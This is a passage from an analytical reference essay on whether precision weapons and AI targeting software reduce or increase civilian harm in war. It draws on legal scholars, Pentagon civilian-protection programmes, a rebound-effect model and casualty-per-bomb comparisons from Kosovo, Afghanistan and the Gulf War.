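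John Fabian Witt, a legal historian who has taught courses with Moyn, makes two objections in Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*. The first is that law has for centuries helped strong states fight. Seventeenth-century armies forbade pillage partly because soldiers who robbed villagers were not fighting the enemy, and in 1856 the European naval powers banned private warships, on which weaker countries relied. The second is that Moyn gives too little weight to technology, since drones and guided missiles made the present kind of war possible. Both objections are to the second premise as Moyn states it, that humane conduct is what leads a state to fight more. They do not count against the claim that precise weapons make force easier to use, and Witt's point about technology supports it.

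In *The Long and the Short of the History of the Laws of War* (2021), Moyn answered that *Humane* does not deny that laws of war are old, but claims that rules meant to reduce suffering in combat hardly existed before the 1970s and that wide public attention to them is newer still. As late as 1973 the lawyer Richard Falk complained that only international lawyers had noticed the legal arguments about Vietnam. This is a good answer on the history, but it does not show that the new attention to humane conduct prolonged any war. In the reply to the four reviewers, Moyn calls humanisation one factor among many and agrees with a critic that changes in the law followed events more than they led them.

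In Just Security's *Many Problems with Forever War*, two employees of an organisation that protects civilians make a different objection to a lecture in which Moyn asked whether the war on terror was "too humane". They agree that remote warfare has made it easier to enter conflicts in more places, but deny that humane conduct is the reason. They argue that governments use drones mainly to avoid losing their own troops, and that the public tolerates the wars because officials hide or undercount the civilian dead. Like Witt, they dispute Moyn's explanation of why states use more force. But by pointing to the ruins of Mosul and asking for whom the war had been too humane, they strengthen the claim that the harm falls on the weaker side.

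If humane conduct prolongs wars, reformers face a painful trade-off between reducing civilian casualties and ending wars sooner. They avoid that trade-off if secrecy is the cause, because publishing the casualties can make war both less cruel and harder to continue. The two employees also feared that others would use Moyn's argument to justify brutality as a way to end wars quickly. Moyn rejects that conclusion, noting that brutal wars can also last a long time. He wants people to oppose both the brutality and the war.

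The New Republic's reviewer doubts that the American public ever cared much whether its wars were humane, and notes that Azerbaijan, Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have all used drones without pretending to fight humanely. This is a strong point against Moyn's explanation, because it suggests that governments adopt these weapons even where nobody needs to be reassured about civilians. It does not count against the simpler claim that governments use drones because they are cheap and spare the attacker's own soldiers.

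None of these replies tests whether the extra force outweighs the lower harm per strike. *The Paradox of Power* (2019), an article in the Houston Law Review, comes closest. It argues that the wars of liberal democracies now do much less damage than past wars, although weapons have become far more powerful. But the number of such wars may have grown as each became less deadly, and a comparison with the world wars cannot show what would have happened in a place like Somalia if the United States had had no drones. Moyn's lecture suggested that humane war might kill fewer people in the short term and cause more suffering in the long term. Witt thinks Moyn's real objection is to strong countries dominating weak ones, which could continue even with very few deaths.

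### How AI adds targets

International law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett extend the argument to AI in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They coined "warification" for the process by which activities, places and technologies not usually associated with war come to count as legitimate parts of it. Armed forces can do this without new law by stretching existing rules to cover more occasions for using force and more kinds of target.

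AI contributes by finding associations and unusual behaviour in large amounts of data. Analysts working by hand might never notice a car that took an odd route or a building where a suspected militant rents one of the flats. Once software marks the car or building, it becomes a candidate for attack. Dorsey and Moffett expect the result to be "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

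Software supplies possible targets quickly, and a loose reading of the law makes it acceptable to attack them. When in doubt, attackers must legally presume that a person is a civilian, so a moderately high score from the software should lead to more checking rather than a strike. Dorsey and Moffett say that states instead prioritize the proportionality test, accepting some civilian deaths, and neglect the slower work of verifying the target.

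Dorsey and Moffett offer limited evidence that total harm has risen. They point to the high number of civilian deaths in the 2026 war in Iran, but one cannot tell from that number alone how many of the targets came from software, or whether American forces would have carried out fewer strikes without it. They themselves leave open whether AI lowers the threshold for using force.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, argues that claims for automated targeting confuse weapon accuracy with target identification, which more accurate weapons cannot improve. The fighters targeted in counterterrorism campaigns wear no uniforms, so analysts infer who belongs to an armed group from people's behaviour and contacts. According to Suchman, association with a category of suspects can be enough to make someone an "imminent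 threat", without evidence that the person is planning an attack.

More data may not correct this. Developers call the human-labelled examples they use to build their software the "ground truth". Suchman explains in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) that software reproduces the assumptions in those examples. If the people who wrote the labels had a mistaken idea of what a militant looks like, the software can repeat the mistake and still do well when tested against their labels.

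Good software can also mark many civilians as fighters when fighters are rare. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and a program marks 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. Its list would contain 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians. If an army attacked everyone on the list with perfectly accurate weapons, more than half of the people it aimed at would be civilians.

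Suchman also cites a study by Lindsay, who served in an American special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. Lindsay found that the targeting process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the area and its preference for raids. The unit fulfilled its mandate to produce targets but sacrificed understanding of the local people. This single case predates Project Maven, but it supports the idea that a headquarters built to find targets will keep finding them.

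Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, took the opposing view in 2021, arguing that armed forces have a moral duty to pursue AI that might reduce misidentification. Like the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Work saw misidentification as the main cause of accidental attacks, but called the benefit of AI an unproven hypothesis. Suchman replies that software cannot improve on the human classifications it learns from. This argument is persuasive when the software classifies people as members of an armed group, because images do not show membership, but less so for a tank or an outdated database entry, where a new photograph can correct the label.

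Suchman notes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* that neither the Pentagon nor its allies publish the details outsiders would need to judge whether their systems identify threats correctly. As a civilian comparison, Suchman cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1 percent of the predictions matched reported crimes. Predicting crimes is a different task from recognising fighters, so the figure is only a reason for caution.

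Suchman believes the war in Gaza changed the main argument for AI from greater accuracy to faster production of targets. An army that values software for producing targets quickly can carry out more strikes without having to persuade anyone that the strikes have become more humane.

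## The case that rules and intentions matter more than tools

Some analysts think both supporters and critics of precise targeting give the technology too much weight. Supporters credit better weapons with saving civilians, and critics blame them for making force too easy to use. In these analysts' view, the same aircraft or software can kill few civilians or many, depending on its users' orders and training and on whether anyone investigates when a strike goes wrong. Intentions matter too, since an attacker who wants to hit civilians can do so more reliably with an accurate missile.

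Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, has made this case in most detail. In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) describe protecting civilians as a process that runs from training and planning, through the strike, to assessing the damage, responding to it and learning from it. They criticise officials who talk as if a drone's precision were enough to protect civilians. One of their examples comes from ground operations in Iraq in 2005 and 2006, where American soldiers often shot civilians they mistook for attackers, such as drivers who approached a checkpoint too fast. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli had the troops study what had caused past shootings, and civilian casualties fell significantly.

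### Drones and piloted aircraft in Afghanistan

Lewis's best-known evidence compares how often drones and piloted aircraft harmed civilians in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. It draws on classified military records of air strikes and the civilian casualties they caused. The military published only a summary, in June 2013. According to that summary, drone strikes were "an order of magnitude", or about ten times, more likely to cause civilian casualties per engagement than strikes by piloted aircraft. A month earlier, President Obama had said that conventional air power was far less precise than drones.

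Many news outlets misreported the result. Mediaite's headline, *Drone Strikes Kill Ten Times More Civilians Than Manned Aircraft*, is typical, and the Guardian article that broke the story, *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (Ackerman, 2013), opened with much the same claim. But Lewis had compared rates per strike, and piloted aircraft made far more strikes.

*Playing a blinder*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, relays Lewis's explanation of two easily confused terms in the summary. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties. Drone engagements were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties, but the average number of casualties per incident was nearly the same for both kinds of aircraft.

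A hypothetical example shows why the headlines' conclusion did not follow. According to Geographical Imaginations, drones accounted for 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period, so suppose they carried out 100 of 2,000 engagements.

| | Drones | Piloted aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 100 | 1,900 |
| Share causing civilian casualties | 10% | 1% |
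| Incidents | 10 | 19 |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Total civilian casualties | 40 | 76 |

In this example, drones are ten times as risky per engagement and still cause about half as many casualties as piloted aircraft. At these rates, they would cause more in total only if they carried out more than one in eleven engagements. The true totals are unknown, partly because one engagement can involve several weapons. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised the headlines but assumed that similar figures per incident meant similar totals, until a reader corrected the mistake.

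### Why the drones did worse

Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote in a military journal that one reason was that drone crews and analysts had limited training in avoiding civilian harm. The center's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes* (2013) gives two more reasons. A drone's camera gives a narrow view, like looking through a drinking straw, and its operators often worked in a different place from the analysts studying the target. Holewinski told the Guardian that "it's not about the technology, it's about how the technology is used."

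The training explanation supports Holewinski's conclusion, but the other two partly contradict it, because a narrow view and a scattered crew are to some extent features of the drone. The two kinds of aircraft may also have had different jobs, and the published summary does not say whether Lewis allowed for that. The study is good evidence against the idea that drones inherently spare civilians, but weaker evidence that training matters more than equipment.

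Lewis and Vavrichek trace most incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Troops killed people who seemed to be planting bombs but were digging drainage ditches. They also mistook people for fighters because those people were near fighters.

Both kinds of mistake occurred in Uruzgan province in February 2010. A drone crew watched two civilian vehicles and decided they carried Taliban fighters on their way to attack American special forces. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was hostile too. A military lawyer following the video knew the rules of engagement and the current order restricting air strikes, and there was an alternative plan to have helicopters stop and check the vehicles. Before anyone could carry it out, two attack helicopters fired on the vehicles and killed between 15 and 21 civilians.

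The strike complicates both sides of Lewis's comparison. Piloted helicopters fired the missiles, but the drone crew made the mistake, so anyone counting strikes by type of aircraft could blame the wrong one. The strike also happened under unusually strict rules, which suggests that a good order is not enough if the people watching the screen misread what they see. Lewis responds that orders are only part of the process, and that forces must also learn from earlier mistakes of the same kind.

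### Two commanders and two campaigns

General Stanley McChrystal issued rules restricting air strikes in July 2009, when he commanded the coalition in Afghanistan, to calm public anger over civilian deaths. General David Petraeus succeeded him in mid-2010 and reversed the restrictions. By February 2011, Ackerman reports, air force pilots were flying ten bombing missions a day, nearly double the rate of the year before.

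That increase required no new weapon, which supports the view that commanders decide how much force to use. But the United States had also sent many more troops to Afghanistan, and more fighting on the ground would have led to more requests for air support under any commander.

Petraeus had requested an independent study of several years of casualty incidents, after the military had repeatedly investigated single mistakes, promised to prevent them and then made similar ones. The findings led to changes in the coalition's 2010 orders, and Lewis and Vavrichek report that the incidents then became less deadly. Petraeus did not simply abandon care for civilians, and his case shows that a force can loosen one rule and tighten another at the same time.

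The CIA was meanwhile flying drones over the border in Pakistan under separate rules, and increased its strikes as McChrystal reduced his. Lewis and Vavrichek calculated from the records of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, that 64 percent of these CIA strikes killed civilians before 2008, 34 percent in 2008 and 2009, and about 13 percent from 2010. The CIA used drones throughout, so the choice of aircraft cannot explain the fall. Better intelligence or equipment might explain some of it, as might changes in the rules.

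Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* criticises how Lewis counted these deaths, particularly the decision to treat everyone of unknown status as a civilian. The law requires attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt, but some of the unknown dead were surely fighters. The article also notes that in 2013 civilian deaths from drones fell almost to zero in Pakistan while reportedly rising sharply in Afghanistan. This reverses Lewis's ranking of the two campaigns but fits the broader argument that rules and intentions matter more than tools, since the same kind of aircraft had such different results in the same year.

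### The 2022 plan and the cuts

A commander's orders tend to lapse when the commander leaves or the war ends. NATO forces in Libya in 2011, for example, had to relearn the main lessons from Afghanistan. In August 2022 the Pentagon tried to make such lessons permanent with the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and data. It also placed staff at the regional commands, some of whom acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. Congress then required the centre by law. Officials put the cost of the whole effort at about $80 million a year.

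The Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing the plan at the end of 2024. Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, quote the resulting report in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, although slow hiring and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had delayed the work. The steering committee had been inactive since December 2024, so some of the problems began before the change of administration. The inspector general later rated all 11 objectives "at risk" because work on them had stopped.

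Hegseth, who took office in January 2025, regarded the civilian-protection programme as "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality", according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026). He asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the staff cut, the mildest option, and two asked to keep everything. The Army's civilian leadership favoured abolition. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Hegseth did not announce a decision, but ProPublica reported that the programme lost almost all of its funding.

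| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about 24, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command (Middle East) | 16 | 1 |

The figures for the centre come from an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), and the others come from ProPublica. Turse also reports that the centre scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Software may help nine people read more reports, but it cannot replace the missing records or give the staff access to an investigation. Officials told Turse that the centre may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the girls' school at Minab.

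Central Command had warned that cutting its team would increase the risk of "target misidentification". It also told Hegseth's staff that the programme made its forces "more lethal", perhaps partly to appeal to a secretary who valued lethality. The misidentification warning is more useful evidence because the command made it before the strike on the school.

Before the cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), American safeguards included checking several sources of intelligence and having teams advise on the civilians around a target. These safeguards should catch mistakes like an outdated record of a building. But nobody has shown that a full team would have caught this one, with so many targets to check at the start of a war. The Pentagon also acknowledged killing 153 civilians in its spring 2025 campaign in Yemen, but the cuts were still under way then.

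In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. That would be 35 percent of its former size, the level nine commanders had asked for a year earlier.

### Whether tools change the rules

Lewis's argument treats rules and tools as separate, but new tools may make rules harder to maintain. Suppose a general can review 12 targets a day and the staff prepares ten, so requiring the general's approval doesn't slow the campaign. If software then produces 300 targets a day, the same requirement leaves 288 of them waiting. The general can let them wait, spend less time on each one or allow junior officers to approve strikes. Spending less time on each target weakens the check even though the written rules stay the same.

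Lewis and Holewinski give an example of this pressure. They wrote that training drone crews to protect civilians was "in direct tension with the increasing demand" for drones and missions, because the training took up crews' time.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an essay about AI in the wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, largely agrees with Lewis. It argues that AI amplified existing military failures rather than causing them, and that more accurate software will not reduce civilian harm unless doctrine changes. But the essay also reports that Israel's software produced as many targets in a month as analysts used to produce in a year, which leaves less time to check each one. If so, the software affects how targets are checked as well as carrying out policy. Israel also raised its limit on civilian casualties in Gaza, though that alone does not show whether the larger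 supply of targets was the reason.

There is evidence that leaders loosen rules without such pressure. Petraeus relaxed the limits on air strikes years before Project Maven existed, and the Trump administration loosened the rules for Somalia in 2017, when Maven had barely begun. Hegseth's reported objections to the civilian protection programme were political, and ProPublica mentions no backlog of targets. These cases show that leaders can loosen the rules without AI, but AI may still affect the rules once a headquarters depends on it.

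The order of events would help settle whether tools or intentions matter more. If commanders first complain of unused targets and then lower the rank needed to approve a strike, the tool probably led to the rule change. If a government first decides to bomb more heavily and then buys software to find targets, the intention came first. Planning documents would be better evidence than public statements, because officials may give a military reason for a change they wanted anyway.

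A stronger test would compare headquarters that received the software at different times under the same national policy. Researchers would need the number of targets proposed each day, the share approved, the time spent on each review, the rank of the person approving and the civilian casualty limit. If limits loosened and reviews grew shorter at the headquarters that had the software, but not at those still waiting for it, the software would be the likely cause. If all the headquarters changed together after a new order from the capital, Lewis's view would gain support. Researchers could also study what happens when a government tightens the rules but keeps the software. A lasting fall in strikes would show that leaders can still restrain a headquarters with thousands of targets ready to hit.

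## When more strikes outweigh less harm per strike

If a new weapon or program halves the civilian harm of an average strike, total harm rises only if the attacker more than doubles the number of strikes. Whether that happens depends on how much cheaper the technology makes a strike and how strongly leaders respond to the lower cost. Economists have argued about a similar problem since 1865, first in relation to coal.

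### Coal and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would exhaust Britain's coal sooner, though many Victorians hoped they would make it last longer. The coal an industry burns is the number of factories multiplied by the average amount each burns, just as total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If a blast furnace needs less coal, iron becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Jevons thought the extra furnaces would eventually burn more coal than the better design had saved.

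Jevons reported that in Scotland, the coal needed for a ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He also described Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it burned almost no coal in total. Similarly, a bomb that would kill too many bystanders for any commander to approve goes unused, and greater accuracy could lead commanders to use it.

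The Scottish figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because railways and a larger population would have raised demand for iron anyway. Jevons also made an exception for homes, where he thought people could burn less coal and leave most of the saving to later generations.

Economists now call the extra use that follows a fall in cost the rebound effect. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines its size as:

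rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

Suppose more efficient cars could save 100 litres of petrol, but their owners drive further and save only 70. The rebound is the share of the potential saving that is lost, here 30 percent. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which economists call backfire.

Backfire is possible but far from automatic. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, report that typical estimates of how energy demand responds to price imply a direct rebound of 30 to 40 percent, and they argue that these estimates tend to be too high. The economy-wide rebound is harder to measure. Stern cites one group that put it at no more than 60 percent and two recent studies that found about 100 percent.

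Christopher Shay, in *The Jevons Paradox and the Economy of Drone Strikes*, applied the idea to drones after an American strike in Pakistan killed the Taliban leader Akhtar Mansour and his civilian taxi driver in 2016. In Shay's example, a cruise missile would kill a militant leader and 20 civilians, while a drone would kill the same leader and 10 civilians. Because each drone strike kills fewer civilians, officials are tempted to attack lesser militants they would previously have left alone. A second drone strike brings the civilian deaths to 20, the same as the missile, and a third brings them to 30. Shay assumes that officials respond this way and does not measure how many strikes they add.

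### A small model

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has three equations:

cost of a strike: c = m + p·h

number of strikes: N = A·c^(−e)

total harm: H = N·h

Here m is the cost of finding and hitting a target, including staff time, weapons and the risk to the attacker's own forces. The expected civilian harm is h, and p is the political cost to the attacker of each unit of that harm, for example in lost votes, angry allies or legal trouble. A stands for everything else that affects the number of strikes, such as the strength of the enemy. The exponent e is the attacker's sensitivity to cost. Halving the cost leaves the number of strikes unchanged if e is 0, doubles it if e is 1, and multiplies it by eight if e is 3.

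Suppose h falls by 1 percent. Only the political part of the cost depends on h, so the cost of a strike falls by p·h/c percent, and the number of strikes rises by about e·p·h/c percent. Total harm rises only if this increase is greater than the 1 percent fall in harm per strike:

e × (p·h/c) > 1

A fall in m also makes strikes cheaper and more numerous but doesn't change the harm each one does, so total harm rises at any e above zero.

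Suppose m is 50, p is 25 and h is 2 civilian casualties per strike. The political cost, p·h, is 50, so each strike costs 100 in total. Suppose also that the attacker starts with 100 strikes a month, which cause 200 casualties. The factors in brackets compare total harm with that starting point.

| Change | Cost of a strike | Strikes, e = 1 | Casualties, e = 1 | Strikes, e = 3 | Casualties, e = 3 |
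|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 (1.00) | 100 | 200 (1.00) |
| h halved | 75 | 133 | 133 (0.67) | 237 | 237 (1.19) |
| m halved | 75 | 133 | 267 (1.33) | 237 | 474 (2.37) |
| Both halved | 50 | 200 | 200 (1.00) | 800 | 800 (4.00) |

Halving the harm per strike, h, would prevent 100 casualties if the number of strikes stayed the same. If the elasticity of strikes, e, is 1, additional strikes offset 33 percent of that reduction, so only 67 casualties are prevented. If e is 3, they offset 137 percent of it, and total casualties rise by 37.

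Greater accuracy alone backfires only if the attacker is very sensitive to cost. Since half the cost is political at the start, e must exceed 2 before even a small fall in h raises total harm. If h halves, e must exceed about 2.4, because the political share of the cost shrinks as h falls. Energy economists have noticed the same damping when only part of a cost falls. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite figures suggesting that American drivers' time cost them more than six times as much as their fuel, so cheaper fuel makes a trip only slightly cheaper overall.

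A large enough gain in precision reduces total harm even when e is 3. If h falls by 90 percent, a strike costs 55 and the attacker carries out about 600 a month, but those strikes cause 120 casualties. With these numbers, total harm drops below its starting level once h has fallen by more than about three-quarters. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when weapons are precise enough to make leaders more willing to strike but still kill a fair number of civilians.

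### Accuracy and speed

A program that warns of people near a target lowers h if it works, while one that lets the same staff prepare more targets lowers m. An armed force may use both and describe them together as more precise targeting, but evidence that the first reduces harm per strike does not show that the second is harmless. If e is 1, halving m cancels the benefit of halving h.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell describe a similar rebound for time. Faster transport could give travellers more free time, but they may use some or all of it to travel further. A headquarters that saves hours on each target can likewise spend them checking targets more carefully or finding new ones. The model assumes it finds new ones. If staff used the time for checking, h would fall as well.

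Some technologies make strikes both cheaper and less harmful to bystanders. Guided bombs did both, and although each bomb costs more than an unguided one, each target requires far fewer weapons and aircraft. Better target identification could also do both, by sparing civilians and wasting fewer weapons on the wrong building.

A lower m may reduce h directly. In *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2011) points out that commanders who send a team into hostile territory may feel pressure to attack under poor conditions, because it would be hard to send another team later. A drone crew that is in no danger can wait until a street is empty. But faster software can raise h if analysts have less time to notice a mistake.

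The political penalty, p, differs between attackers. If p is zero, lowering h gives the attacker no added reason to strike, so it always reduces total harm. But such an attacker has little reason to lower h, and will still strike more often if m falls. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler argue that the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen deliberately bombed farms, wells and other civilian sites. In their view, the coalition would have considered most of these targets a waste of unguided bombs, but precision weapons made them worth attacking. For an attacker that wants to hurt civilians, greater accuracy can raise h as well as lower m.

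### Where the model may mislead

A shortage of missiles, aircraft or crews can limit the number of strikes. Suppose the attacker in the example can carry out no more than 150 strikes a month. With e at 3 and h halved, commanders would want 237 strikes, but the limit holds casualties to 150, fewer than before. If m is halved instead, casualties still rise, but to 300 rather than 474. Once an attacker has reached such a limit, further gains in speed or accuracy add no strikes, so greater accuracy saves lives.

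Cheap drones make munitions supply a less reliable limit on the number of strikes. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) reports that a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the United States makes 50,000 artillery shells of 155 mm caliber a month. Ukraine as a whole can afford about four million drones a year, or more than 300,000 a month. Many of these drones carry no weapon or miss their targets, so production figures only indicate how many strikes are possible. An attacker may also run short of targets worth hitting, unless it starts to accept less important ones.

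The political price may rise as weapons improve. If people believe a missile can hit a single room, they may be less willing to accept a dead family as an accident. Anderson reports that military personnel worried about the public expecting no collateral damage, and the Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* suggests that drones have reduced some critics' tolerance for civilian casualties to nearly zero. If p doubled whenever h halved, a strike in the example would still cost 100, the number of strikes would stay the same and casualties would halve. The price could also fall if voters stop following a distant war.

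The model also counts every casualty as an addition, although some strikes replace an artillery barrage that would have killed more people.

On the other side, h leaves out much that civilians suffer. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* used phone records to find that American drone strikes in Yemen from 2010 to 2012 caused large numbers of civilians to leave their homes. The measure h also leaves out deaths in the chaos after a government falls. Conetta (2017), in *‘Precision warfare’*, cites estimates of 160,000 dead from the war and its aftermath in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq. But these totals include people killed by insurgents and in ground fighting, and a less precise invasion might also have brought down both governments.

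A model of total harm also cannot determine how much force is justified. Anderson (2012), in *Efficiency in Bello and Ad Bellum*, argues that an "easier" resort to force is not the same as one that is "too easy", because "too easy" implies a correct amount of force, which nobody can calculate. This is a fair objection to treating every additional strike as a wrong. It does not answer the claim that the additional strikes kill more civilians than precision saves, because that claim only compares numbers of deaths.

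### The questions that divide the three views

Some people think precision reduces harm, others fear that it makes force easier to use, and others emphasize the rules governing force. Much of their disagreement is about five questions of fact.

1. *How strongly do leaders respond to cheaper force?* Critics need e to be well above zero, and much higher still if accuracy alone is to backfire. Anderson doubts that these incentives matter much, because other considerations usually outweigh them when governments decide to fight. Yet Anderson also says that ideal drones would surely have changed American calculations before the 2011 intervention in Libya. Economists estimate such responses for fuel from long records of prices and sales, but a strike has no market price.

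2. *What was holding the attacker back?* If it had too few analysts, faster software will add many strikes and better accuracy will add few. If leaders feared the reaction to civilian deaths, accuracy will matter more. The writer Jeff E. Stern takes the second view of the Paveway laser-guided bomb, saying in a Carnegie Endowment interview that it "solved a political problem as much as a tactical one".

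3. *Does harm per strike stay low?* Supporters of precision expect it to, while Conetta expects air forces to "spend down" the added safety on riskier targets.

4. *What would have happened otherwise?* Anderson argues that many small operations may take the place of a large war, so the number of times a country uses force is a poor measure of harm. They might also provoke a larger war, and Anderson calls the outcome an empirical question.

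5. *Can rules limit total harm when strikes are cheap?* *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that a stricter standard for American drone strikes in Pakistan prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, which supports those who put rules first. But a rule that judges strikes one at a time can permit any number of them. Shay therefore proposes a limit on civilian deaths in each area over a set period, after which commanders could launch no more missions there. Such a limit would cap total harm whatever the value of e, provided that the attacker counted the dead honestly and did not raise the limit when it became inconvenient.

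## American air campaigns from Kosovo to Somalia

The guided share of American bombs rose from less than a tenth in the 1991 Gulf War to about 70 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was 35 percent in the 1999 war over Kosovo and 56 percent in Afghanistan, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Lowering risk*. Other sources give somewhat different shares but show the same steep rise. Estimates of civilian casualties are much rougher, but they show no matching fall in deaths per bomb, which suggests that accuracy alone does not determine how many civilians die in air strikes.

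### Kosovo and Afghanistan

The best count of civilian deaths in Kosovo comes from Human Rights Watch, which found credible evidence of 488 to 527 deaths in 90 incidents. Its researchers spent 20 days in the field interviewing witnesses and compared their accounts with NATO's bombing data. Conetta (2004), in *Disappearing the Dead*, calls this the definitive study and notes that just 12 of the incidents caused about two-thirds of the deaths. The Yugoslav government claimed at least 1,200 dead. According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 20 of about 23,000 NATO munitions caused collateral damage or civilian casualties, which is hard to reconcile with 90 fatal incidents.

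Nobody counted the dead in Afghanistan as thoroughly. Conetta estimated that the fighting killed between 1,100 and 1,300 civilians from 7 October to 31 December 2001. He relied on Western reporting, gave less weight to poorly supported figures and excluded probable combatants. He checked his figures against interviews with survivors and surveys of hospital records, and extrapolated for incidents that reporters had barely covered. For Afghanistan and the 2003 Iraq war together, this method produced about half the total reached by taking press accounts at face value.

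Other estimates are well above and below Conetta's. The economist Marc Herold added up press reports and counted 3,767 deaths in three months. Herold's *US Bombing and Afghan Civilian Deaths* puts the toll at well over 3,000. The American Journalism Review objected that the numbers in such tallies can grow as reports are passed along, as when a refugee reports eight deaths, Taliban officials say 30, and the larger number enters the total after websites and a newspaper repeat it. The magazine preferred an Associated Press reconstruction from February 2002, which found 500 to 600 deaths.

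The table uses Conetta's estimate. Its munitions figure for Afghanistan is inferred from the roughly 4,200 satellite-guided bombs dropped by late December, which were about a third of the total.

| | Kosovo, 1999 | Afghanistan, October–December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | about 23,000 | about 12,600 |
| Guided share | 30–35% | 56–70% |
| Civilian deaths | 488–527 | 1,100–1,300 |
| Deaths per 1,000 munitions | 21–23 | 87–103 |

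By these figures, each bomb killed about four times as many civilians in Afghanistan as in Kosovo. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians* cites an estimate of the same size.

Even with the numbers most favourable to the Afghan campaign in place of Conetta's, the death rate per bomb was no lower than in Kosovo, though the share of guided weapons was nearly twice as high. StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002) put the total at 22,000 bombs by April 2002, about 60 percent of them guided. Dividing the Associated Press's death count by that total gives 23 to 27 deaths per thousand bombs. This calculation favours the campaign because many of the bombs fell after the news agency had finished counting.

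Deaths per bomb is also unfair to guided bombs, because it counts unguided bombs that land in empty fields and kill nobody. StrategyPage estimates that about 40 percent of attacks hit their targets in Kosovo and 75 percent in Afghanistan. If those percentages apply to individual bombs, there were about 55 civilian deaths per thousand hits in Kosovo and 115 to 140 in Afghanistan. Counting only hits makes guided bombs look better than they do in the table, but civilian deaths per hit still doubled.

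### Why the rate rose

The wars in Kosovo and Afghanistan differed in more than the bombs used. The Christian Science Monitor mentions Afghanistan's difficult terrain, its few fixed military targets and the problem of telling fighters from civilians. Conetta adds that a war's aims affect its toll, and toppling Afghanistan's government was a more ambitious aim than driving an army out of Kosovo. Allies also had more say in the Kosovo war. France resisted bombing the headquarters of the Yugoslav Socialist Party because journalists worked there and planners expected as many as 250 civilian casualties in nearby flats.

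The term "guided" had also come to include cheaper, less accurate weapons. Laser-guided weapons could cost $250,000 each, while a $20,000 kit turned an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. The satellite-guided bomb had a typical miss of 10.3 metres in tests, and as recently as 1998 the American standard for a precision weapon had been 3 metres. Conetta argues that large warheads compensated for the lower accuracy. A 2,000-pound bomb kills or severely damages almost everything within 35 metres, so it can miss by 10 metres and still destroy both its target and neighbouring buildings.

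The writer Fred Kaplan, quoted by the Monitor, thought guided weapons had "emboldened commanders" to attack targets that required great accuracy, so more of the misses mattered. He also calculated that the Kosovo bombing killed as many civilians per ton of bombs as the Rolling Thunder campaign over Vietnam in the 1960s. Meilinger, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that civilian casualties in American wars have dropped dramatically since Vietnam. Both can be right, since the United States dropped far more bombs on Vietnam, but in that case the lower toll would be the result of fewer bombs rather than better guidance.

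The Gulf War fits the same pattern. On 13 February 1991 two laser-guided bombs hit their target, the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, and killed 408 civilians. American intelligence had picked up military signals from an antenna on the roof, but a cable connected the antenna to a communications centre 300 yards away. William Arkin, who studied the bombing for a Harvard team, told the Monitor that the attack accounted for more than 10 percent of all civilians killed in the air war. That implies fewer than 4,100 civilian deaths from about 250,000 bombs and missiles, or at most 16 per thousand. The war with the smallest share of guided weapons therefore had the lowest rate of civilian deaths, probably because so many of the bombs fell on an army in the desert.

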